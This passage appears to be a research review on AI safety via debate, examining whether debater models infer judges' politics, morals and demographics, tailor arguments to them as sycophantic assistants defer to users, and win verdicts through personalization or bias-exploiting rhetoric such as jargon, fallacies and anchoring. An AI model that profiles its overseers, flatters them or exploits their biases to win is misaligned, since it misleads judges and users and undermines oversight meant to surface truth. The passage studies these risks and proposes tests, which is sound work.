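Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, tested other traits with much simpler tools. They took more than a million comments by Reddit users who had stated their gender, age, country or Myers-Briggs personality type, converted the comments into numerical vectors, and trained basic classifiers on them.

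The researchers reported results as the gain in macro F1 over always guessing the most common group. Gender had the largest average gain at 0.254, followed by being from the United States (0.248) and being under 25 (0.242). The four personality traits gained between 0.204 and 0.227. These gains look larger than they are, because always guessing one group scores only about 0.33 when the groups are equal in size. A gain of 0.25 then gives a score of about 0.58, while random guessing scores 0.5. The researchers had screened combinations of community and trait in advance and kept the promising ones, so the averages are probably higher than they would be across Reddit as a whole.

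A community's topic was a poor guide to what its members revealed about themselves. Comments in feminist communities were not especially useful for predicting gender. Comments in communities about money were more useful, and Agarwalla and Sayer suggest that people there state their circumstances outright, for instance by mentioning that they are single men. A judge of the park debate might do the same by writing that she walks her children through the park to school. Introversion was easier to predict in a community about Donald Trump, where people wrote longer and more argumentative comments, than in r/teenagers, where they wrote short jokes and slang.

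They did not test religion or ideology. Their results matter for judge modeling mainly because inferring age and nationality can be the first of the two steps described above.

### Moral outlook and religion

Moral foundations theory divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and a questionnaire measures how much weight a person gives to each. These weights are close to what a debater would want to know about a judge, such as whether the judge puts care or order first.

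Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, used 107,798 Facebook posts by 2,691 people who had completed the questionnaire, about 40 posts each. They classed each person as high or low on each moral concern and trained classifiers to predict these labels from the posts. Scores ranged from 0.62 for care to 0.66 for purity, while chance would give 0.50 to 0.54. With about 40 posts per person and labeled examples to train on, the classifiers predicted moral concerns about as well as GPT-4o predicted party from one text.

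Llama 3.1 8B, a language model tested without training examples, did worse than the trained classifiers. Its score was either 0.41 or 0.60, but it is unclear which because the morality and party rows of the comparison seem to have been swapped. Neither score is much evidence of what a current frontier model could do.

Moral vocabulary alone is a poor guide to a person's moral concerns. *MFTCXplain* (2025) describes a 2021 study in which the link between people's explicitly moral words and their questionnaire scores varied from one concern to another. Models that used all of a person's words explained significantly more of the differences between people. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) gives a similar account, apparently of the same study. Even the stronger links between a single kind of word and a moral concern are weak. Sourati and colleagues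 found that people who cared more about purity used more religious words, but the correlation was 0.206, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in purity scores.

Conversation may give a model better material than old posts. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a language model inferred people's values from casual chats, using a standard list of 19 values that differs from the moral foundations. Without knowing which was which, participants compared a chart of the model's inferences with a chart of their own survey answers. Three quarters thought the survey chart represented them better, and one quarter preferred the model's. The model did poorly on values that never came up in the chats. A debater would have the same difficulty with a judge who discusses only parks.

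A search found no tests of how well models infer a writer's religion. Lee and colleagues' high score on arguments about religion was for inferring the writer's political party, so it does not show whether the model could tell a Catholic from a Baptist or an atheist.

The closest result comes from *Beyond the Name* (2026), which gave open-weight models résumés without identifying details and asked for each applicant's ethnocultural group. Every model identified the right group every time when the remaining cues were strongest, but accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% across models when the cues were faintest. Even then, the models named a group instead of declining to answer. A judge's religion might likewise be easy to infer if she mentions volunteering with her parish and much harder otherwise. A test with only obvious cues would make all debaters look equally capable.

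### How weak cues add up

A judge seldom gives a debater one decisive cue, but several poor ones can be worth more together. Suppose that the two types of judge are equally common and that a debater has five cues, each pointing to the right type 60% of the time. If the cues are independent and the debater goes with the majority, it is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

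If a debater guesses something about a judge by majority vote from five independent cues, each right 60% of the time, the guess is right 68% of the time. How sure the debater can be of a particular guess depends on the size of the majority. Each cue multiplies the odds by 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4) in the direction it points, and opposing cues cancel. The debater can therefore be 60% sure after a three-to-two split, 77% sure after four to one, and 88% sure after five to none.

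With the win rates from the park example, a debater that is 60% sure of a judge's type should still make the common appeal, which wins 55% of the time. It gains by tailoring only when at least four cues agree, which happens with 42% of judges. If it tailors for those judges and makes the common appeal to the rest, it wins about 58% of debates. If it knew every judge's type, it would win 70%. Lee and colleagues relied on the most confident texts about a person, which is useful for much the same reason.

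Real cues are seldom independent. For example, a judge might ask who will clean the park, mention noise at night, and ask how close the tents would be to houses, all because she lives beside a park. If three of the five cues always agree for such a reason, they always form the majority, which is then right only 60% of the time. If the other two cues point in opposite directions, a debater that treats the three as independent will be 77% sure when it should be 60% sure. It will then drop the common appeal for one that wins 54% of the time.

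There are signs of this in the Reddit results. GPT-4o scored 0.578 on single non-political texts, and a majority vote over each person's texts raised this only to 0.613. With roughly 20 independent guesses per person, a majority vote should have been right about three quarters of the time. Some of the shortfall may come from people who had few texts, but much of it probably arises because a person whose writing misleads the model in one post also misleads it in the next.

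### From posters to judges

The politics of the people in these studies are easier to infer from text than an average judge's would be. Everyone in the Debate.org sample had chosen to state a party, and everyone in the Reddit sample was active in a partisan community. Lee and colleagues point out that such people are more willing than most to signal their politics. Someone recruited to judge AI debates may have weaker views or keep them private.

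The labels are also imperfect. Reddit users can misstate their age or gender, as Agarwalla and Sayer acknowledge. Lee and colleagues inferred a Reddit user's party from the community where the user's comments were well received. Five of the researchers checked 50 comments by hand and agreed with that label 85% of the time on average. This shows that the comments sounded partisan, but not how their writers vote.

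Party is also a rough proxy for the outlook that matters in a given debate. In a debate about parks, some Republicans put care first and some Democrats put order first. The studies of party cover only American Democrats and Republicans, so they provide no evidence about independents or judges in countries with different parties.

A judge may write only two or three lines per debate, whereas the Facebook users had 40 posts each and the Reddit users had texts from about 20 communities. *DAIQ* (2025) tested the extreme case by asking models about the author of a single question that contained no demographic information. The right response was to decline to guess. A debater rewarded for winning has little reason to decline, although it would do better to fall back on the base rate. But a judge's few lines are about the contested question itself, and in the Reddit results, a single political text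 was nearly as revealing as all of a person's non-political texts pooled.

A model's confidence may be unreliable for unusual people even if it is reliable on average. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) is a case study of three texts by writers of known age, chosen to go against stereotype. Six frontier models misjudged a writer's age, and their confidence did not match their accuracy. Three texts cannot show how common such errors are. But a debater that expected churchgoers to put order first would make the same kind of mistake with a churchgoing judge who puts care first.

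Judges may also edit their comments with AI tools, which changes the cues. Sourati and colleagues had three language models polish texts by people whose traits were known. Classifiers trained on the originals were less accurate on the polished versions, falling from 0.664 to 0.591 at predicting the party of members of Congress and from 0.640 to 0.578 at predicting moral concerns, though they stayed above chance. They also labeled more of the Republicans as Democrats after the rewriting. A debater may therefore form a wrong profile of a judge who polishes her comments, rather than being unable to form one.

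Other differences make the published figures too low. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and far more capable models are now available. A debater could also learn from verdicts during training which cues matter, whereas the models in the party study were given at most a couple of examples.

A designer can avoid most of these problems by running the test on the judges who will serve. Each judge fills in a short questionnaire on the outlook at issue, whose answers the debaters don't see. After the debates, the designer gives the debater model everything it could see of each judge, including comments, questions and stated probabilities, and asks for the probability that the judge belongs to each type. The designer then compares the model's Brier score with the score from stating the pool's base rate every time. Repeating this with the comments from one debate, and then from five debates with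 the same judge, shows how much more a debater can infer after meeting a judge repeatedly. The test measures what the model can infer when asked for a profile. A different experiment is needed to find out whether it forms a profile without being asked and acts on it.

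## Testing whether debaters defer to the judge as assistants defer to users

A model that can work out a judge's outlook when asked may still ignore it when it argues. Most evidence on whether models act on what they know about a reader comes from AI assistants, which tend to move toward their users' views. In the closest experiment with debaters, models told about a judge often chose to defend the side that would suit that judge. Most debate protocols assign the sides, so the findings about assistants only partly apply to debaters.

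### Users who state their politics

Research on sycophancy in language models goes back to Perez and colleagues (2022), who used test questions written by other models, and Sharma and colleagues (2023). *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) credits both groups with establishing that instruction-tuned models match users' beliefs at the expense of truth. According to *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), Sharma's group also found that models often dropped a correct answer when the user pushed back with something like "Are you sure?"

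It is unclear whether more capable models defer more. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites work by Wei and colleagues in which larger models were more sycophantic, including on political questions when told whether the user was liberal or conservative. Nogueira and colleagues cite a 2025 study of longer conversations in which larger models were less sycophantic. In both studies, training models to be good assistants made them more sycophantic.

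Assistants can defer to users of one party more than the other. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes an experiment by Törnberg and Schimmel in which the prompt gave the user a randomly chosen identity. Models showed less liberal bias with conservative users and accommodated them more than they accommodated liberal users, possibly because the models' default answers already suited liberal users.

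*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of a user's identity and a user's opinion. The researchers gave 13 models short news items with evidence for both sides. In one item, stricter air-quality rules had raised investment in renewable energy by 22% and manufacturers' compliance spending by 12%. Each model wrote up to 200 words of commentary in each of four conditions. It was given either no information about the user, only the user's political type, only the user's opinion, or both. Three LLM judges scored the commentary from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and the researchers measured how far each score moved from the condition with no user information.

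A model that shifted a lot toward stated opinions did not necessarily shift a lot toward identity labels, or the reverse. When a model was given both cues, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts. An identity label can affect a model only if the model guesses what such a person thinks, which is the same step as judge modeling. In a debate, a judge who writes that cities should house people first gives an opinion cue, and one who mentions her parish gives an identity cue. Testing a debater with only one kind of cue would be weak evidence of how it responds to the other.

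Fu and colleagues also gave five of the models their own political personas. The persona changed a model's initial position but had little effect on how far the user then shifted it. Assigning a debater a side might similarly fix its conclusion while still letting it tailor its argument to the judge. This evidence is only suggestive, because a persona constrains a model less than an assigned side does.

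### Users whose politics the model has to infer

For two weeks, Jain and colleagues had 38 American college students send their ordinary queries to a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini, about 90 queries each. They then gave these conversation histories to several models and measured two kinds of sycophancy.

Agreement sycophancy meant telling users they had done nothing wrong. The test used ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the person asking was at fault. Without any user history, models took the person's side between 30% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 73% (GPT-4.1 Mini) of the time. Giving each model a short profile distilled from the user's history, with an instruction to personalize, raised the estimated rate by 45 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The full conversations raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points, respectively.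 For Llama 4 Scout, the conversations raised the rate by 25 points, while the profile had no significant effect. Neither significantly changed the rate for GPT-5.1.

Some of this increase was unrelated to the user. Random conversations about other subjects, with no personal details, raised agreement by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Long context alone can therefore make a model more agreeable, so an auditor who adds a judge's comments to a debate could mistake this effect for tailoring.

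Perspective sycophancy meant explaining a political topic in a way that fit the user's outlook. Students read pairs of short explanations of topics such as immigration and taxes, one written with their history and one without, and rated on a four-point scale how closely each reflected their own views. On average, the history made no significant difference. But the model also guessed each student's politics, and the students rated how accurate the guesses were. When they rated a guess very accurate, the explanation scored about 0.4 points higher with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.24 points higher with GPT-4.1 Mini than when the model made no guess.

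This is the closest the assistant research comes to showing the full chain from cue to profile to changed argument. But the researchers did not vary the profile's accuracy themselves, so students whose politics were easy to guess may have differed in other ways, such as having discussed politics with the chatbot. The study also tested only two models on this point.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, looked at how the content of ChatGPT's answers changes with a user's political opinions. They gave it four opinions typical of either a Republican or a Democratic voter, on gun rights, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination, without naming a party. They supplied the opinions either as custom instructions, which users write themselves, or through ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. They then asked eight questions, mostly on other subjects,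 in fresh sessions.

The answers differed most on open questions. When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT suggested border security, school choice and term limits for Congress to the Republican persona with custom instructions, and school funding, electoral reform and clean energy to the Democratic one. The answers about the effects of climate change were similar.

Two answers could also recommend the same thing for different reasons. In the versions that used memory, both personas were told that America should improve education. The Republican persona was given the reason that teaching national history and civics would bridge divisions, and the Democratic persona was given the reason that education supports democracy and social mobility. A debater could do the same without leaving its assigned side, since only the reasons change.

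The study's numbers are weaker evidence than its examples. The researchers compared answers by Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Republican and Democratic answers had an average similarity of 0.24, whichever way the opinions reached ChatGPT. But the Republican answers produced in the two ways were no more similar to each other, at 0.23. ChatGPT usually answered each question once per condition, so chance probably explains some of the differences. The Democratic answers were somewhat closer to those for a user with no stated opinions (0.31 and 0.32) than the Republican answers were (0.25 and 0.26), which fits Törnberg and Schimmel's finding.

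### Users who argue back

Nogueira and colleagues tested whether assistants give way when a user argues with them. They ran 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, including abortion, gun access, free will and vaccine safety. Claude Opus 4.6 played the user, who agreed with a claim, disagreed with it or was undecided. In the direct version, the user asked the assistant's opinion with growing insistence over five turns. In the indirect version, the user argued the topic without ever asking for an opinion.

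Another model classified the assistant's last reply in each conversation as endorsing the claim, rejecting it, staying neutral or refusing. The researchers counted an assistant as sycophantic on a topic if it endorsed the claim to the user who agreed and rejected it to the user who disagreed. The table gives the percentage of topics on which selected assistants were sycophantic.

| Assistant | User asks for an opinion | User argues a side |
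|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 78.9 | 89.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3 | 76.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.2 | 94.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 31.6 | 23.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7 | 36.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1 | 86.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| Median of all 13 | 50.0 | 78.9 |

The rate rose for every assistant except Kimi K2. Nogueira and colleagues describe the increase as two- to threefold, but the median rose by a factor of about 1.6, and the changes for individual assistants ranged from a slight fall to a fourfold rise. Some assistants gave way even on settled science, such as evolution, when the user argued against it. Because Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not give way, the researchers conclude that assistants give way to argument because of their training and that developers can reduce this.

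The measure may count some reasonable behavior as sycophancy. The assistant heard five turns of argument from one side and none from the other, so an assistant that judged each case on what it had heard could well agree with both users. The label also depends on a single conversation with each user. Even so, a debate judge who argues in her comments might draw more deference than one who only states a view, though judges usually write much less than these simulated users did.

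### Debaters that could choose their side

In the closest experiment with debaters, Carro and colleagues (2025) let models choose a side after reading about the judge. They began with 250 moral and causal scenarios and 50 contested questions of opinion. Four models (OpenAI's o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times, and each model's most common answer counted as its prior belief. The researchers then reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145 of the original 300.

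For each remaining question, the researchers described a judge who would probably disagree with the model. For example, when a model had put duty above retribution, they described a vindictive judge inclined toward vigilante justice. They told the model in the prompt that its goal was to convince the judge and win. They asked it to choose a side with and without the description, for both debate and consultancy.

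The paper plots how often each model abandoned its prior belief and describes the pattern in words, without giving percentages in the text.

| Model | Judge described | Judge not described |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Switched often, more in debate than in consultancy | Rarely switched |
| GPT-4o | Switched often, more in debate than in consultancy | Rarely switched, slightly more in debate |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Switched often, more in consultancy than in debate | Rarely switched |
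| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Switched often, more in consultancy than in debate | Rarely switched |

The researchers compared the two conditions using McNemar's test, which is designed for paired yes-or-no results. In both formats, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

Carro and colleagues call the switching sycophantic, but it may also be ordinary strategy, as when a lawyer free to choose a side considers the jury. The model had the instruction to win with and without the description of the judge, so that instruction alone does not explain the difference. The experiment had no condition in which the model knew about the judge but had no reason to persuade them, so it cannot separate a habit of deference from a sensible way of trying to win. The distinction may matter little in training, because the reward for winning supplies the goal.

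Discarding the questions on which models wavered probably removed some of the most evenly contested ones. It left questions such as whether a student should look up answers during an online exam. It is striking that models would defend conduct they had firmly rejected, but such questions differ from the park question, on which thoughtful judges disagree.

All the judge descriptions also opposed the model's belief. Testing descriptions of judges who agreed with the model, or descriptions unrelated to the question, would have shown whether the models were following the judge's outlook or whether any description made them less settled.

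### What the verdicts in that experiment can show

The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did not play the person described to the debaters, so the debaters' switching shows that they tend to take that person's side but not whether doing so would have helped them win. All four models won more often when they defended their prior belief, which was the position the described judge would have disliked. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The judge may instead have shared the debaters' beliefs. It chose the same position in 84.5% of repeated judgments of a question when the debaters spoke simultaneously, and in 85.9% when they took turns, whichever models were arguing. The researchers suggest that its prior beliefs played a substantial part. If most of the models agree that students shouldn't cheat, the debater who argues this has an advantage that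 has little to do with sincerity.

In a separate comparison, however, GPT-5-chat read pairs of arguments by the same model, one for the model's prior belief and one against it, and more often rated the argument against it as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Debaters that switch sides to suit a judge may therefore write arguments that look good, so an auditor could not expect to find the switch by looking for weak arguments.

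The study also doesn't show how the arguments themselves changed. The researchers held no debates without a description of the judge, so there are no matching transcripts to compare. They trained none of the models, and all four are now well behind the most capable ones. Carro and colleagues did not repeat the test in their 2026 study.

### Where debaters differ from assistants

An assistant can defer to a user by agreeing, but a debater assigned to argue for permission cannot agree with a judge who opposes it. The debater can still defer by changing its reasons, as ChatGPT did for the two personas, or by leaving out points the judge would dislike.

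Assigning sides matters a good deal because a debater with an assigned side cannot give in to its opponent. In *multi-agent debate*, by contrast, several models discuss a question with a known answer and may change their minds. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied cases in which the models began by disagreeing and at least one was right. With two models and no judge, the models failed to agree on the right answer in 55% to 86% of these cases, depending on the models and the questions. In some of the failures the models kept disagreeing, but in others the model that was right gave in to the one that was wrong.

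Debaters can still drift from an assigned side. Carro and colleagues (2026) required each debater to follow a consistent line of reasoning because they were concerned that models trained to be truthful would otherwise converge on a shared position and express it in different words. If debaters can drift toward the truth, they can presumably drift toward the judge's views as well.

How a debater can defer also depends on the judge's own view. A debater whose side the judge already favors can defer much as an assistant does, by confirming what she thinks. Its opponent has to argue from her values to a conclusion she initially rejects. We can learn little about this second case from studies of assistants, which mostly measure how far a model moves toward the user's conclusion.

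Debaters also face an opponent, whereas no one in the study by Nogueira and colleagues could object when an assistant gave way. Expecting an opponent had no consistent effect in the 2025 debate experiment, where it made two models switch sides less and two switch more. But the models chose whether to switch before anyone had argued, and an opponent's actual replies might have more influence on what a debater says in later rounds.

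Finally, debaters and assistants are rewarded differently. People who rate an assistant's answers may reward agreement because it is pleasant. A judge can enjoy a compliment and still vote for the other side, so training a debater on verdicts would reinforce flattery only when it changes votes. It would equally reinforce any other appeal that changes votes, including appeals the judge would not recognize as deference.

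### Predictions for debaters

The table lists what the work on assistants suggests about debaters and whether the 2025 debate experiment tested it.

| Prediction | Evidence from assistants | 2025 debate experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A debater that can choose its side will choose the judge's | Assistants often adopt the user's side | Tested and supported in four models |
| Expecting an opponent makes this less likely | None | Tested, with mixed results |
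| A debater with an assigned side will fit its reasons and omissions to the judge | Changed reasons in ChatGPT's answers | Not tested |
| It will do so more when its judge profile is accurate | Supported in two models | Not tested |
| Stated opinions and identity labels will affect it separately | Supported across 13 models | Not tested |
| A judge who argues will draw more deference than one who only states a view | Rate higher in 12 of 13 assistants | Not tested |
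| Tailoring will win more verdicts from judges who hold the view | None | Not tested, because the judge did not hold it |
| Training on verdicts will strengthen these effects | Assistant training increases sycophancy | Not tested, because the researchers trained no models |

Testing the prediction about verdicts requires judges who hold the views that the debater is told about. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) comes closer to this by using LLM judges that played people with particular beliefs about COVID-19, in personalized and non-personalized settings. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. But accuracy measures the judge's performance, so it doesn't show how many votes a tailored argument gained.

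The third prediction matters most for ordinary debates, where the protocol assigns the sides. A designer could test it without any training by running a swap test with a care-first judge and an order-first one, holding the opponent's speeches fixed. Two of Fu and colleagues' labels would help score the transcripts. One marks framing bias, such as loaded contrasts or hedging only one side's claims, and the other selection bias, where a text omits one side's facts. Every debater's speech is one-sided, so the useful result is how these features change between judges, not whether they appear.

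The test should include a control in which the judge's comments are equally long but unrelated to parks or politics. Without it, a designer could not tell tailoring from the general effect of added context that Jain and colleagues found. Running each condition several times would also show how much the speeches vary when the judge stays the same. The ChatGPT study could not separate this variation from the effect of the user's politics.

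## Measuring whether tailored arguments win more verdicts

A debater gains from tailoring only if it wins verdicts that a general argument would have lost. The direct test would give one debater a profile of the judge, withhold it from the opponent and count the votes. A search found no published experiment that did this. In the closest experiment, either both debaters knew the judge's beliefs or neither did, and judges were about equally accurate in both cases. Research on personalized persuasion outside AI debate has found effects ranging from none to large. Debaters can also win verdicts from human judges with rhetorical tricks that require no knowledge of who the judges are.

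### Judges with known beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues report the closest experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). They used COVID-19 as the topic because many people hold firm beliefs about it, yet researchers can check specific claims against the evidence. They surveyed 650 Americans and chose 68 as judges. Half of the judges held mainstream views, and the other half were skeptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks do not work.

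Each judge read a claim, such as that pregnant women with the virus run a higher risk of severe illness, and said whether it was true and how confident they were. They then went through three rounds with either two debaters or a single consultant, all GPT-4o, and answered again. The AI advisers could cite articles, including misinformation the researchers had collected to support the false side, but the judges could not look the articles up. The advisers started with no information about the judge, but judges had to write at least 50 characters of feedback in every round, which could reveal some of their beliefs.

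Judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy was about 15 points for mainstream judges and about 5 for skeptics, but a test of whether the advantage depended on judges' beliefs was inconclusive (p = 0.13). Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate, improving their Brier score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335.

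The comparison probably makes debate look more effective than it is, because the debate judges were a stronger group with more practice. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well.

In the second half of the study, Rahman and colleagues replaced the human judges with persona-based judges, each of which was GPT-4o instructed to judge as one of the human participants. The persona gave the participant's age, gender, politics, religion, income and education, along with yes-or-no answers to 13 questions about COVID-19. The debaters saw the persona in one condition but not in the other. The consultants who saw it had instructions to use it to their advantage and to put winning ahead of absolute honesty.

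| Judge | What the debaters knew about the judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Persona-based GPT-4o | The whole persona | 78.5% |
| Persona-based GPT-4o | Nothing in advance | 77.3% |
| People | Nothing in advance | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | No persona to know | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B without a persona | No persona to know | 70.7% |

The paper plots the matching consultancy accuracies but doesn't give the numbers. Every kind of judge was less accurate in consultancy than in debate. The researchers state only one gap, 19.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and describe it as the largest. That puts Qwen's accuracy in consultancy at about 51.7%, barely above chance. Since no gap was larger, persona-based judges must have scored between 59.5% and 78.5% when the consultant saw the persona, and between 58.3% and 77.3% when it did not. These ranges are too wide to show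 whether consultants misled judges more often when they saw the persona.

The 1.2-point difference between the two debate conditions could be due to chance. If each condition had about as many debates as the human study, which had 448, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to five points in either direction. In the published consultancy prompts, the version with the persona also has stricter rules about citing evidence. If the debate prompts differed in the same way, those rules could have raised accuracy on their own.

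The personas also may not have represented people well. When LLM judges and human judges ruled on the same claims after a debate, they agreed 67.9% of the time without personalization and 66.1% with it, where chance would give 50%. In consultancy, personalization raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. The persona-based judges were also right more often than the people they imitated. If a persona does not make a model vote as the person would, appealing to that person's outlook would have little effect on the model, and the experiment would understate how many verdicts tailoring can win.

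The researchers also had two models rate the persuasion strategies in the transcripts from the human study. Debaters pointed to conflicting evidence in 67% of cases, whether or not the judge was a skeptic, and they rarely tried to build rapport or encourage empathy. Because these debaters had no profile of the judge, the ratings show how GPT-4o argues by default about medical facts, not whether it would tailor its arguments if given a profile.

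### Why accuracy can hide an advantage

Accuracy measures how often the correct side wins, while win rate measures how often a particular debater wins. The two can be completely unrelated when both debaters have the same information.

Suppose the debater on the correct side wins 77.3% of the time when neither debater has a profile of the judge, as in the COVID-19 experiment. Suppose also, for illustration, that having a profile multiplies a debater's odds of winning by 1.65.

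| Who has the profile | How often the correct side wins |
|---|---|
| Neither debater | 77.3% |
| Both debaters | 77.3% |
| Only the debater on the correct side | 84.9% |
| Only the debater on the incorrect side | 67.4% |

If only one debater has the profile and it argues each side equally often, it wins (84.9% + 32.6%) / 2, or nearly 59% of its debates. Without the profile it would win 50%, so the profile adds almost nine percentage points. Comparing the first two rows, as Rahman and colleagues did, does not reveal this gain because the two debaters' advantages cancel. Their result suggests that knowing the judge did not help the debater on the incorrect side much more than its opponent, but it gives little evidence of how much a profile helped either of them.

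Win rate and accuracy can also move in opposite directions, so an auditor who records only one can miss a change in the other. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), researchers made consultants more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the best. The consultants won more often, and judges became less accurate. For example, a hypothetical consultant argues for the right answer half the time. If it convinces the judge 80% of the time when it is right and 40% when it is wrong, its win rate is 60% and the judge is correct 70% of the time. If better rhetoric raises those figures to 90% and 60%, the win rate rises to 75% and the judge's accuracy falls to 65%. In the paper's debates, however, more persuasive models led judges to more correct answers.

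Accuracy can't be measured on the park question, so the win rate is the measure to use. Measuring it properly requires the setups in the last two rows of the table, where only one debater has the profile, and judges who really hold the views in the profile. The protocol should also assign the sides. Carro and colleagues found that models that can choose tend to take the side that suits the judge, so the win rate would otherwise include the benefit of an easier side.

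Even this test would show only what an untrained debater can do with a profile. GPT-4o received the persona in a prompt and had not been trained to win debates with one. Told that a judge distrusts vaccines, it might still cite health agencies that the judge also distrusts. A debater trained on thousands of verdicts could learn which sources such a judge accepts, which doubts to raise first and when to ignore the profile. The debaters could also cite evidence on both sides of the COVID-19 claims. The choice of appeal probably matters more on moral questions, where there is less evidence to cite.

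### Personalized persuasion outside AI debate

Researchers have tested personalization more directly in one-on-one persuasion. In the best-known experiment, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Salvi and colleagues had participants debate online with either another person or GPT-4, and gave some opponents personal information about the participant. According to *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), GPT-4 with demographic information was more persuasive than a human opponent in roughly two-thirds of trials. Gizmodo reported the result as an 81.2% increase in the odds of changing someone's mind, compared with debates between people.

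The 81.2% and 64% figures are probably the same result in two forms, since odds 81.2% better than even correspond to a probability of about 64%. The increase in odds does not mean that GPT-4 changed 81% more minds. If a human opponent changed 30% of minds, GPT-4 would change about 44% with the same increase in odds.

Both figures compare a personalized GPT-4 with people, but a designer of AI debates needs to compare the personalized version with GPT-4 arguing without personal data. Without that data, GPT-4 still did better than people, but by less, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.31). Part of the 81.2% comes from GPT-4's general skill at arguing, so personalization does not explain the whole advantage, even though the result was significant only with the data. Human debaters did not gain as much from the same information, so the benefit depended on the speaker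 knowing how to use it.

Evidence from donations is more mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two experiments comparing generic appeals, appeals personalized to the reader, and appeals personalized to the wrong reader. Appeals personalized to the reader raised more money than generic ones only in the second experiment. Those personalized to the wrong reader did worse than generic ones in both. The researchers suggest that a message plainly meant for somebody else seems less relevant than a generic one.

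Debates could use the same control. If a debater given the judge's profile beats one given a stranger's, the difference comes from the profile's content. If the two do equally well, the profile may only have made the debater write more carefully or at greater length. The control would also show how much a wrong profile hurts the debater's chances of winning.

For political messages, the evidence for personalization is weaker. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested messages that GPT-4 had tailored to individual readers, and *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* lists their study among those that found no effect. In a larger experiment on conversations, published in *Science* (2025), Hackenburg and other colleagues found that training a model to persuade and changing its prompt each affected persuasion more than personalizing its arguments did. In its literature review, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026)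 notes that some large studies found that tailoring added little when the generic prompt was already strong.

Moral reframing is closer to what a debater would do with the park question. Feinberg and Willer, two social psychologists, found that a political argument is more persuasive across the political divide when it appeals to the listener's moral values rather than the speaker's. The care and order appeals are reframings of this kind. *Sensed but Not Told* reports that messages fitted to personality or values have also beaten generic ones in some experiments with language models. But studies of moral reframing usually compare an argument that fits the audience with one that fits the other side, which in the park example means comparing 70% with 30%. A debater could always use the common appeal instead, so the gain that matters for training is from 55% to 70%.

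This literature settles less than its size may suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one of the studies it reviewed explicitly used personalization, while the others showed everyone the same kind of message. Most also measured only outcomes, such as attitude change, and not the psychological process behind them, so they offer little help in predicting which profiles a debater could exploit.

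### Rhetoric that ignores who the judge is

A debater that knows nothing about its judge can still win votes by exploiting weaknesses that most people share. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how many votes this wins in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They generated debates about detective stories with known solutions, in which one debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals using one of four techniques and left the opponent's speeches unchanged. The techniques were placing information so that it anchors the judge's later thinking, arguing fallaciously, using professional-sounding jargon, and writing at greater length. The rewriting helped the correct debater in half of these debates and the incorrect one in the other half, so the researchers could separate the effect of the rhetoric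 from the effect of being right.

Each of 369 people judged one debate. Across the four techniques combined, the rewritten side's win rate rose by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). For a debater that would otherwise win half its debates, that interval corresponds to winning between 53% and 64% of them.

The size of the effect depends partly on how Liu and colleagues chose the dialogues. They first showed every rewritten debate to six LLM judges and kept it only if at least one switched toward the rewritten side and none switched away. Unscreened rhetoric might have a smaller effect, but the screened figure is arguably the relevant one for a training designer, since training also selects for arguments that win. The debaters here followed instructions, so the experiment does not show whether training would lead them to the same techniques.

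Judges who noticed the rhetoric seemed to resist it. When asked after the verdict which side had used a biasing technique, 30% of judges answered correctly. They had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. This fits the idea behind the disclosure test, but judges who had already voted against a side may have been readier to find fault with it.

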